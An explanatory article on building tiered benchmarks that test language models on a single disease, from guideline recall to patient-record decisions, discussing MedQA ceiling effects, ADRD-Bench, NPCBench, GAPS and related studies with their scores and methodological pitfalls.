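# Tiered benchmarks for testing language models on a single disease, from guideline facts to patient-level decisions

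## What is a tiered benchmark for one disease, and why build one?

A tiered disease benchmark tests how well a language model handles one disease, in layers that run from textbook facts to decisions about individual patients. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. A tier is a layer whose items all require the same kind of performance.

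Much of the raw material comes from clinical practice guidelines, documents in which an expert body recommends care for a condition, often with a grade for the evidence. Each guideline contains many recommendations, which state what to do for which patients. In cancer, two of the main publishers are the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) and the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology (CSCO). Benchmark builders typically turn recommendations into factual questions for the lowest tier, write vignettes (short patient cases made for testing) for the middle tier, and use real patients' records for the top tier. Every item needs a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct and many papers call the gold standard.

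### One rule in three forms

A single rule from the treatment of colorectal cancer shows how the tiers differ. Once this cancer has spread to other organs, some patients benefit from cetuximab or panitumumab, two antibodies that block EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that passes growth signals inward. RAS proteins relay those signals inside the cell. In about half of patients a mutation in one of the RAS genes keeps the relay switched on whatever happens at the receptor, and the antibody then brings side effects without benefit. Oncologists therefore use anti-EGFR antibodies only after RAS testing. (For one mutation, KRAS G12C, they can pair the antibody with a second drug aimed at the mutant protein, but it takes a RAS test to find that out too.)

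A benchmark might test the rule with a factual question, such as "Which genes must a laboratory test before a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer receives cetuximab or panitumumab?" The reference answer is KRAS and NRAS. The question reveals that a test is necessary, and a model that saw the recommendation in its training text can answer by recalling it.

A vignette tests the same rule through a patient's case. A 62-year-old woman has cancer of the sigmoid colon, with metastases in both lobes of the liver that surgeons cannot remove. She is active and has no other illness. Her tumour is microsatellite stable and has no BRAF mutation. Her oncologist proposes chemotherapy with cetuximab, and the model is asked what should happen next. The reference answer is to get a RAS result before the first dose of cetuximab, and to start the chemotherapy alone if she cannot wait. The case never mentions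 RAS, and because it lists two other tumour markers, the laboratory work looks finished. The model has to recall that cetuximab requires a RAS result and notice that the case doesn't include one. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between applying a rule to an explicit question and recognising a problem that nobody has stated. Printing "order RAS testing" as option B would remove most of the difficulty, because the model would then only need to recognise the right answer.

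The third form replaces the tidy summary with a patient's record up to a decision point, the moment at which the model must choose, and includes only the information her doctors had then. Suppose she is at a clinic visit after her first chemotherapy has stopped working. The record holds scan reports, blood results, operation notes and two years of letters. The RAS result, if there is one, is in an addendum to an old pathology report, and is shortened in a later letter to "KRAS normal", with no mention of NRAS. The model has to find the result and judge whether the laboratory tested everything the rule requires. It then has to weigh that result against facts that were not in the vignette, such as the numbness that earlier chemotherapy left in her hands. The person building the item must remove everything dated after the visit, since a later note that she "tolerates panitumumab well" would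 give the answer away. The guideline may also leave more than one option open, so two oncologists reading the same record can reasonably choose different drugs.

All three forms use the same rule, so a model that answers the first but fails the third probably had the rule available and failed to find the result, identify the gap or weigh the other information. A benchmark made only of patient records could not distinguish those failures from a lack of guideline knowledge.

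### General exams near their ceiling

General medical benchmarks existed well before single-disease ones, so a benchmark for one disease needs some justification. The best-known general benchmark is MedQA, whose English part has 12,723 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, 1,273 of them in the test set. The *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, shows a typical question. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease of a chloride transporter, a history of chronic bronchitis and an infertile brother, and the solver must choose which of four statements about a vitamin deficiency is most likely true of her. This requires recognising cystic fibrosis, recalling that it hinders the absorption of fat-soluble vitamins, and picking the option about slow blood clotting, a sign of vitamin K deficiency.

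Models now get nearly all such questions right. The scores below come from Vals AI and two papers from late 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). *From Small to Large* also compiles the older results.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Date of test | Reported by |
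|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 96.9% | 6–8 October 2026 | Freyer and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 96.8% | 6–8 October 2026 | Freyer and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning effort | 95.1% | 6–8 October 2026 | Freyer and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 23 September 2026 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 23 September 2026 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
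| o1 | 96.5% | as of 16 April 2026 | Vals AI |
| GPT 5.1 | 96.4% | as of 16 April 2026 | Vals AI |
| GPT-4 | 86.1% | 2023 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Codex | 60.2% | 2022 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

The pass mark for humans is 60% and the usual figure for experts is 87%, so models went from barely passing in 2022 to outscoring experts about two years later. Scores have hardly moved since then. The top two models in October 2026 are one question apart, with 1,233 and 1,232 correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, still led the Vals AI list in April 2026, ahead of GPT 5.4 and every other newer model on it. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new releases. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models.

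Not every general exam has reached that point. Nananukul and Kejriwal found a best score of 83.8% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions on which experts get 90%. According to *Sage-Med* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol scored 91.9% on the four-option version of MedBullets, a set of board-preparation cases, but only 61.3% on the text questions of the harder MedXpertQA. A harder exam would therefore separate models again for a while, but it would keep two features that matter for the RAS case. As Freyer and colleagues point out, the questions supply the options, and they are written on the assumption that the information given is enough to choose one.

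Language models score much higher on medical questions when they can see the answer choices. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with and without the choices, and used another language model to judge whether each free answer matched the key. Without the choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Some of that drop is surely an artefact. Without its four options, the cystic fibrosis question has several correct answers, including night blindness and weak bones, but a model that gives one of those gets no credit. Still, an average loss of 31 points makes it hard to read a MedQA score of 95% as the share of clinical questions a model could answer without answer choices.

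The questions have also been public for years, so they, or the text they came from, may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. To test for it, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest model could do this for about one in four questions. Multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct, though those questions may also be easier. Most correct answers were to questions the model could not reconstruct, so familiarity seems to explain only part of the scores.

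### Few questions on any one disease

Even an exam with plenty of headroom would be a weak test of any particular disease, because its questions cover the whole of medicine. In *ADRD-Bench*, Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues (2026) measured this for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias by searching twelve public medical benchmarks for items containing words such as "Alzheimer's" and "dementia". MedQA had 98 among its 12,723 questions, or 0.77%. MedMCQA had 1,148 among 193,155, and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, had 46 among 5,000. Only MEDIQA exceeded 2%, with 50 among 383. These counts are rough, because the search term "AD" can stand for other things and a vignette may describe a dementia without naming it, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. If the 98 MedQA questions are spread evenly, about ten of them fall in the test set, and a model could get all ten wrong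 and still score above 95% overall.

The subject matter was also narrow. The team checked by hand and found only seven items about caregivers' work, which is a large part of dementia care. ADRD-Bench therefore has two components. The first gathers 1,352 existing dementia questions from seven of the benchmarks. The second adds 149 new questions on daily care, 120 of them true-or-false and 29 multiple-choice. The team wrote these from the teaching materials of Aging Brain Care, a US dementia care programme, and a senior clinician who had led the programme's design reviewed them.

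The team tested 33 models and published the results in February 2026. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, scored highest on the existing questions with 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 91.4% and GPT-5.2 at 89.6%. GPT-5.2 led on the caregiving questions with 96.6%. The strongest models were therefore already close to the maximum score when the first dementia benchmark was published.

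Llama 3.1 8B, the surprising winner, may have seen some of the test questions during training. About 85% of the first component comes from MedMCQA, and the team searched the whole set, including the portion published for training models. The small Llama model answered 87.8% of these dementia questions correctly, but only 58.4% when Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it on 1,000 MedMCQA questions from outside the training portion. Dementia questions may be easier than the rest, but Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, answered only 73.1% of the same dementia questions correctly. Contamination is therefore the likelier explanation for at least part of the Llama scores, and Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues acknowledge the risk for the whole component.

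The averages also hide differences between types of task. Twenty-nine of the 1,352 items ask the model to find an error in a clinical note. GPT-5.2 got 93% of these right, Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 62%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the overall leader, got 45%. Twenty-nine items are too few to rank models with any confidence. They also barely affect the overall score, which comes mostly from exam questions, so a weakness at reading notes doesn't show up in it. A benchmark that reports each tier separately would make that weakness visible.

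One caregiving question that most models failed was what to do when a person with dementia breaks eye contact during a conversation. The reference answer is to pause and try again a few minutes later, since looking away often signals overload, but 79% of models chose to follow the person's gaze and move back into view. Another item was the statement that "the Alzheimer's patient is unable to perform basic activities of daily living", which 85% of models marked as true. The reference answer is false, because people in the early stages usually can perform them. The wording is partly at fault, because a reader could take the sentence as a description of one patient or of the disease in general.

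ADRD-Bench argues for testing one disease at a time, but its two components differ mainly in subject. Both have a fixed set of answers, and neither requires a decision based on a patient's record. Its questions mostly take the first form in the RAS example and only occasionally the second.

### Few tests on real patients

Dementia is no exception. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials. The share that tested treatment decisions on real records must be smaller than 23%, because some studies with real patient data tested other tasks, such as summarising notes.

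*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) still repeats a much lower figure, 5%. That figure comes from a review of 519 studies by Bedi and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, whose search ended on 19 February 2024. The rise from 5% to 23% may reflect real growth, but it is a poor measure of the trend because the two teams sorted different sets of studies by their own criteria.

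Reviews of single fields reach similar conclusions. Of the 31 studies covered by *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 used synthetic or curated cases, which tend to leave out the ambiguity and missing documentation of actual practice. *Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Care and Clinical Decision Support* covers work up to 1 April 2026. Most of its studies were retrospective and used patients from a single hospital, only a minority checked their results on independent data, and the reviewers found no prospective trial across several centres.

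## How can the tiers be defined?

A medical student could answer the factual question about the RAS rule, while the decision from the patient's record is work for a practising oncologist. The later forms of the rule also take more steps of reasoning and give the model different information. Designers usually define their tiers by one of these differences (stage of clinical training, depth of reasoning or amount of information). The other two tend to change with it, so a fall in score from one tier to the next has several possible causes.

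### NPCBench and the stages of specialist training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled the tiers of *NPCBench* on how hospitals train specialists. It covers nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose that is common in southern China and Southeast Asia. Doctors who treat it have to combine tissue slides, MRI scans and blood levels of Epstein–Barr virus DNA, and they revise the treatment as the tumour responds or returns. The benchmark has six levels, L1 to L6, and a separate set of written consultations, O1.

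| Level | Task | Source | Size | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, guideline memory | Multiple-choice questions on recommendations, staging and follow-up | CSCO and NCCN guidelines | 250 questions | Share correct |
| L2, guideline application | Multiple-choice questions on short vignettes | The same guidelines, with 47 clinical cases and 138 constructed scenarios | 185 questions | Average over four clinical groups |
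| L3, image evidence | Reading tissue slides and MRI scans | Hospital images and reports | 69 slides, 200 questions on scan type, 2,700 cards on anatomical structures, 400 T-stage and 400 N-stage cases | Separate accuracy for each task |
| L4, case planning | Choosing the next step from a snapshot of one patient | Patient records | 165 questions, 84 patients | Average over patients |
| L5, longitudinal revision | Successive decisions as a patient's course unfolds | Patient records | 305 questions, 100 patients | Share of decisions correct; share of patients with every decision correct |
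| L6, linked episodes | Slide, MRI stage and care decisions for each patient | Patient records and images | 417 tasks, 100 patients | Care and Strict |
| O1, consultation | Free-text advice | Patient records | 103 questions, 42 cases, 1,726 criteria | Score from 0 to 100 |

Both guidelines support 153 of the L1 questions, while CSCO's alone supports 80 and NCCN's alone supports 17. L2 gives its four groups equal weight, so the 27 questions on side effects and contraindications count as much as the 84 on first treatment. The anatomical cards make up more than half of the 4,777 items outside L6, so an overall average would mostly measure how well a model names structures on a scan.

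Wang and colleagues worked from four design principles, which include competence isolation, evidence-boundary control and clinical determinacy. Competence isolation means each level measures a distinct part of a specialist's skill. Evidence-boundary control means an item contains only what the doctors knew at the decision point, so reviewers removed later treatments, outcomes and other clues. Clinical determinacy means a guideline or expert consensus must support the reference answer on the evidence given. The team therefore stopped scoring six treatment questions in L6, because the records did not settle which treatment was right at that moment. Some, for instance, mixed up drugs doctors had ordered with drugs the patient had received.

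The fourth principle, auditable open-ended scoring, applies to the consultations. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The positive criteria add up to 10 points. Each major error deducts two points and each minor error deducts one, but the score cannot go below zero. The team then rescales the result to a 100-point scale.

### Results across 30 models

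All 30 models took the text tasks, and the 21 that accept images also took L3 and L6. The study appeared in late 2026, but its strongest models are older than those Freyer and colleagues ran on MedQA that October. The results for seven of the 30 models are below, in per cent except for O1, which is in points.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3, T stage | L4 | L5, decisions | L5, patients | L6, Care | L6, Strict | O1 |
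|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 92.5 | 31.0 | 71.9 | 87.9 | 71.0 | 89.9 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 33.5 | 69.2 | 85.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 23.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.2 | 85.8 | 37.5 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 56.0 | 80.6 | 15.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 27.3 | 63.5 | 75.7 | 45.0 | 71.0 | 2.0 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0 | 81.0 | not tested | 51.8 | 74.4 | 42.0 | not tested | not tested | 28.2 |
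| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.2 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 76.1 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 5.0 | 42.4 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 86.0 | 74.5 | 29.0 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

Guideline recall is close to its ceiling at 94.0%, though part of that score depends on the answer options. No model scored above 71.9% on case planning. The best argument for including the planning level is the comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which score within half a point of each other on L1 and L2 but almost 12 points apart on L4.

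Clinicians can easily understand tiers of this kind because each one corresponds to something they expect of a trainee, but differences in scores between tiers are harder to interpret. A trainee has to master one stage before starting the next, but a language model does not. Gemini 3.1 drops 20 points between L2 and L4, then recovers to 87.9% on L5 and 89.9% on the care decisions in L6, so the levels do not run from easy to hard. The subject matter also changes between tiers. Of the 165 planning questions in L4, 100 are about switching drug regimens, while the largest group in L2 is about first treatment. A low L4 score might therefore reflect weak planning or weak knowledge of second-line drugs.

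Some scores don't reflect medical ability. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, got 66.2% on L5 but only 2.4% on L2, far below what guessing would give. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it, which almost certainly explains the L2 score.

The team also checked whether L5 isolates the skill in its name. They removed the time markers from each patient's history, regrouped the entries by content, and asked 20 models the same 305 questions again. If the questions depended on following a course of events, accuracy should have dropped. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 4.9 points, but for the other 19 models the 95% interval around the change included zero. GPT-5.1 got 22 questions right only with the original history and 19 right only with the regrouped version. For most of these models, L5 seems to measure choosing the next step from a long record more than revising a plan over time.

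GPT-5.1 scored highest on the consultations, with 58.4 points, but 14.6% of its answers contained at least one major error. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers as an LLM judge. Physicians checked 1,013 of its judgements and agreed with 70.5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was only 0.39. The judge identified 52% of the criteria that physicians marked as true, which included both points earned and errors committed, so the reported error rates may well be too low.

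### Reading the stage from a scan

The weakest results in NPCBench are on staging. The T stage describes how far the primary tumour has grown, from T1 to T4, and the N stage describes its spread to lymph nodes. The best T-stage accuracy on the 400 L3 patients was 43.5%, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Giving every patient the same answer, either T3 or T4, would have scored 37.5%. For N stage, the best model reached 42.8% against a baseline of 40.0%. Four models answered T4 for all 300 patients whose scans came as ordered groups of slices. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's small lead on T stage did not carry over to a second hospital, where it scored 24.5% on 53 patients and always answering T3 would have scored 58.5%.

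Wang and colleagues traced the failure to misreading of the images. Once a doctor knows which structures the tumour has invaded, staging is nearly mechanical. Invasion of the cavernous sinus, a space beside the pituitary gland, makes it T4. Otherwise, invasion of the skull base or certain nearby bones and sinuses makes it T3, and invasion of the neighbouring soft tissue makes it T2. A program that applied this rule to the reference findings for 18 structures staged 99 of 100 patients correctly. It staged only 36 correctly using Gemini 3.1's findings, or 49 when the team supplied the name of the structure on each card.

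No model got all 18 structures right for more than five of those 100 patients. Hulu-Med-7B, the only model to reach five, staged every T1 patient correctly and none of the other 85, so it had probably marked almost every structure as clear of tumour.

### The arithmetic of joint success

L6 brings the parts together. Each of its 100 patients has one slide to classify, one MRI scan to stage and between one and six care decisions, which makes 100 + 100 + 217 = 417 tasks. The team reports two figures:

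$$\text{Care} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} c_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{Strict} = \frac{100}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \left( s_i \times t_i \times \prod_{k=1}^{n_i} c_{ik} \right)$$

Here *P* is the number of patients (100), *N* is the number of care decisions (217), and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of care decisions for patient *i*. The terms *c*, *s* and *t* equal 1 if the model got the care decision, the slide and the T stage right, respectively, and 0 if it did not. Care is the share of care decisions that are correct. Strict measures joint success, the share of patients for whom every scored answer is correct, because a single zero makes a patient's product zero. The highest Strict score was 23%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

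The two figures also weight patients differently. A patient with six decisions counts six times in Care and once in Strict. The fifteen patients with five or six decisions account for 38% of the Care score.

Any all-or-nothing score will be lower than the average of its parts. Suppose a model's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one task doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The average patient has 4.17 tasks, so a model that got 90% of every kind of task right would succeed with about 0.9<sup>4.17</sup>, or 64%, of patients. The exact figure is 65%, because patients have different numbers of decisions: 52 have one, 23 have two, 3 have three, 7 have four, 8 have five and 7 have six. Occasional, independent errors therefore can't lower a good model's score to 23%.

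The same calculation works with each model's actual scores. Let *c* be its Care score as a proportion and *f* the share of patients for whom it got both the slide and the T stage right. Then

$$\text{expected Strict} = 100\,f \times \frac{52c + 23c^2 + 3c^3 + 7c^4 + 8c^5 + 7c^6}{100}$$

The fraction is the expected share of patients with every care decision correct.

| Model | All care decisions right, expected | All care decisions right, observed | Both image answers right, observed | Strict, expected | Strict, observed |
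|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80% | 83% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 64% | 38% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 71% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 46% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

If a model's errors on the separate tasks were independent, its Strict score would be the product of its single-task scores. For these models, that product is within three points of the actual Strict score, so independent errors would roughly account for what Wang and colleagues call a "composition gap" between high single-task scores and low joint success. With only 100 patients, a modest departure from independence would be hard to detect, since the 95% interval for Claude's 23% runs from 15% to 33%.

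Most of the shortfall comes from errors on the images. Gemini 3.1 failed 89 patients but made every care decision correctly for 72 of them. Its Strict score would have been 83% if it had got both image answers right for every patient, compared with 16% if it had instead made every care decision correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures are 64% and 38%. Slide errors contribute little, because Gemini got the slide wrong for only three of the 19 patients whose scans it staged correctly, and Claude for two of 40.

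Even those T-stage scores are lower than a program could get without looking at the scans. In L6, 58 of the 100 patients are T3 and 99 slides show cancer. Answering "T3" every time would stage 58% of the scans correctly, while the best model staged 52%. If a program answered "cancer, T3" for every patient and those answers were combined with Gemini's existing care decisions, at least 40 patients would come out fully correct, and probably about 47. That is about twice the best model's score of 23%, so the 23% should not be read as the share of patients a model could manage.

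In L6, a wrong stage rarely leads to wrong treatment. The prompt for a care decision includes the model's own reading of the images, and in 133 of the 217 questions it also supplies the N stage, the M stage (distant spread) or the overall stage. A test on 25 patients replaced the readings of 14 models with the reference findings. Care accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +4.1 points, and for 12 of the 14 models the interval included zero. The models also answer each care question separately, without seeing their earlier care answers, so one bad treatment choice does not affect the next. Strict counts errors that happen to fall on the same patient, and provides little evidence of whether one error causes another.

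### Care decisions that models found hard

The 217 care decisions were chosen partly because models got them wrong, so they are not a random sample of decisions about this cancer. The team first ran HealthGPT-Pro-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-27B on a larger set. They kept 25 patients who had matching slides, scans and records. They then ranked another 86 patients, mainly by how many errors the four models had made, and took the top 75. Finally, they dropped every decision that all four models had got right.

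Selecting questions based on the four models' errors avoids a ceiling effect, but it means that a Care score doesn't measure the share of ordinary decisions a model gets right. It is also unfair to those four models and possibly to related models. Three of the four are Qwen models, and a newer Qwen model may share their weaknesses.

The scores are consistent with that. On decisions for the 25 matched patients, Qwen3.6-27B, which was not used in the selection, scored 81.7%, close to Gemini 3.1's 83.5%. On decisions for the 75 patients chosen because models made errors on them, it scored 48.0% and Gemini scored 97.1%. Qwen3.5-27B, which was used in the selection, fell from 78.3% to 45.1%. GPT-4.1 fell almost as far, from 75.7% to 46.1%, so being related to the models used in the selection cannot fully explain the drops. The questions also differ between the two groups, because only the matched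 patients have scored decisions about first treatment. Whatever the cause, a comparison of Gemini 3.1 with Qwen3.6-27B depends on which part of L6 is used, since they nearly tie on one and are 49 points apart on the other.

The slides for the 75 patients are also substitutes from other specimens, all of them cancerous, so for three-quarters of the cohort the "joint" answer is not about the patient's own tissue.

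### Depth of reasoning

A designer can instead sort questions by the kind of thinking they require. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, starting from the NCCN guideline. *GAPS* stands for grounding, adequacy, perturbation and safety. The tiers are levels of grounding, which depends on the evidence behind the answer.

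G1 questions ask for a fact, such as the follow-up interval for an 8 mm lung nodule in a low-risk patient. G2 questions ask for an explanation, such as why multiple ground-glass nodules (hazy spots on a scan) are more common in young Asian women who have never smoked. G3 questions describe a patient whose situation the guideline covers and ask what to do next. G4 questions ask about situations where evidence is lacking and no guideline gives an answer, such as how to manage a lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy.

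The public version has 92 questions and 1,691 rubric criteria. The team published scores for five models in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Level | Questions | GPT-5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, factual | 39 | 0.72 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B around 0.60 |
| G2, explanatory | 29 | 0.70 | The same three around 0.60 |
| G3, decision-making | 17 | 0.68 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.62, Claude Opus 4 0.42 |
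| G4, inferential | 7 | 0.45 | All below 0.35 |

Chen, Sun and colleagues describe a marked decline at G3 and a steeper one at G4. The decline at G3 barely appears in the two best-documented cases, where GPT-5's score fell by 0.02 from G2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed about the same. The drop at G4 is large for every model but is based on seven questions.

This scheme is attractive because the scores seem to show where a model fails. If a model can state a recommendation and explain it, but can't apply it to a patient, then application is the problem. G4 scores are harder to interpret because the reasoning gets harder and the right answer also gets less certain. The pipeline that generated the questions put a case in G3 if the evidence fully supported a decision and in G4 if it supported only part of one. A model may therefore lose points at G4 for departing from a rubric that had little evidence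 to support it. The patients are also synthetic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test, wrote them.

The other three parts of GAPS apply at every depth:

- Adequacy grades completeness. The rubric separates what an answer must, should and might usefully contain. GPT-5 met more than 80% of the "must" criteria at G1 and G2, and all models did much worse on the optional details.
- Perturbation changes the wording of a question and leaves the rubric alone. Irrelevant details hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro at G3 (0.60 instead of 0.62). A false premise in the question cut its score to 0.33.
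- Safety sorts errors by the harm they could do, from irrelevant remarks (S1) to dangerous advice (S4). A single S4 error sets the score for the whole question to zero.

Because of that last rule, a G4 score mixes depth with safety. Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of the S4 criteria at G1 (about three of 91) and 25% at G4 (about four of 16). The increase is worrying, but one fewer error at G4 would have brought that rate below 20%. The scoring looks more reliable than in NPCBench's consultations. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion, and their verdicts matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

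*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its tiers on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers have used since 1956 to rank learning goals. The revised taxonomy runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. The paper reduces these to three levels and ties them to medical school, internship and residency, so its scheme combines depth with training stage. It covers many diseases, but two of its principles would suit a single-disease benchmark well. Every level should test the same body of knowledge (knowledge consistency), and scores should be comparable across levels (metric alignment).

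To keep the knowledge consistent across levels, the low level uses questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and the middle level uses rewritten versions of the same questions. In the rewritten versions, the model must judge a statement true or false, correct a proposed answer, or say whether the right answer is among the options. The high level uses 2,176 hospital admissions whose diagnoses match diseases in the questions, covering 42 diseases. For each admission, the model orders examinations one after another and then names the disease. NPCBench does not match its levels in this way.

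To align the metrics, the team corrected for guessing:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

After correction for guessing, a raw score of 80% becomes 73% on four-option questions and 60% on true-or-false questions. Without the correction, the two results would look equally good.

In 2025 DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.1% at the low level, 42.4% at the middle and 19.4% at the high level. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81.9%, 65.5% and 26.5%. Despite the precautions, much of the drop comes from how the tasks are designed and scored. At the middle level DeepSeek-V3 got 67.4% on correcting answers, not far below its low-level score, but only 6.3% on judging whether the right answer was present. At the high level it named the right disease in 53.6% of cases. Its score was lower because the team multiplies each correct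 diagnosis by the share of the recorded examinations that the model ordered, so a correct diagnosis with half the examinations gets half the credit.

Zhou and colleagues also tested clinicians, which neither NPCBench nor GAPS did. Four clinicians answered a sample of 100 questions and got 68.8%, 54.2% and 23.5% right at the three levels. The high level is evidently hard for people too, at least in this form, so a model's low score there doesn't prove a weakness specific to models.

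In most schemes that rank tiers by depth, the answer format changes along with the reasoning. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, for instance, start with multiple-choice questions about guidelines and move to open-ended interpretation of clinical data. GAPS avoids this by using free-text answers throughout.

### Amount of information

The remaining principle is the easiest to apply cleanly, because a designer can keep the question and the reference answer fixed and change only what the model sees. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) includes such a test with one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On the MedQA test questions, the model scored 86% with the full case and 58% with limited information. On a second set of cases, CRAFT-MD, it scored 91% and 69%. Nothing else changed, so missing information accounts for the losses of 28 and 22 points. The scores with limited information are still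 well above chance for four options, presumably because the options narrow down the possible answers.

*ASCENT* (2026) extends the idea to a sequence by splitting MedQA cases into the sections of a medical record, such as physical examination and imaging results, and releasing them one at a time. After the chief complaint, the model has to give its current impression at every step, which shows whether and when it reaches the diagnosis.

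However, exam cases have a drawback here because their writers knew the diagnosis and chose the details accordingly. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares four versions of the same 1,053 cases. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from a benchmark-style summary than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The reconstruction included vital signs and earlier medical history, but it gave almost no advantage (0.2 points) over the patient's sex and chief complaint alone. A tier with "more information" may thus be easier because someone has already sorted the relevant facts from the rest.

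Tiers based on how much information the model has are also hard to interpret when the question expands along with the information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case has three rounds: the first visit, the first week on the ward and the final work-up. In every round, the model can request test results one at a time before it commits to a diagnosis and a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 68.1% overall. Average scores fell from 58.0% in the first round to 55.1% in the second and 51.2% in the third, although the models had access to more results each round.

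With the extra results, the models gave fewer completely wrong diagnoses, down from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the third. Full credit became harder to earn, because the first round accepts a general diagnosis and the third requires the molecular subtype and risk group. In one case, 26 of the 29 models that had started with the right diagnosis lost full credit by the end. They correctly identified that the patient's bone marrow disorder had turned into acute myeloid leukaemia but did not give its complete classification.

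How much information the models received also depended on their own requests. They obtained about 57% of the available results in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they often stopped after one or two requests. Two models could therefore get the same low score in the third round even though one never requested the genetic tests and the other misinterpreted them. Braitsch and colleagues can distinguish these failures only because they recorded every request.

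## How are guideline recommendations turned into factual questions?

Even a short factual question in the bottom tier, such as the one-line question about RAS testing whose answer is two gene names, takes several steps to prepare. Before writing it, someone has to choose a guideline and an edition, find the recommendation, and record how strong it is and which patients it covers. A multiple-choice question also needs wrong options, and an expert has to check the reference answer, or key, against the source. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a good answer to be marked wrong.

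### Choosing the guideline and the edition

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) document these steps in unusual detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They wrote 160 questions from four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines to study how well one language model can catch another's errors. Sixty ask for facts, 100 describe a patient, and all require free-text answers. The dataset covers several heart conditions and has no formal tiers, but building a benchmark for one disease would require the same work.

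Half of the questions come from the newest of the four guidelines, on valvular heart disease (2025). The team favoured recent editions because it wanted to study the errors that occur naturally when a model may have learned an older one. Only ten questions come from the oldest guideline, on preventing cardiovascular disease (2021), whose content probably appears often in training data. A benchmark made mostly of such long-established advice would produce higher scores but reveal little about whether a model is up to date.

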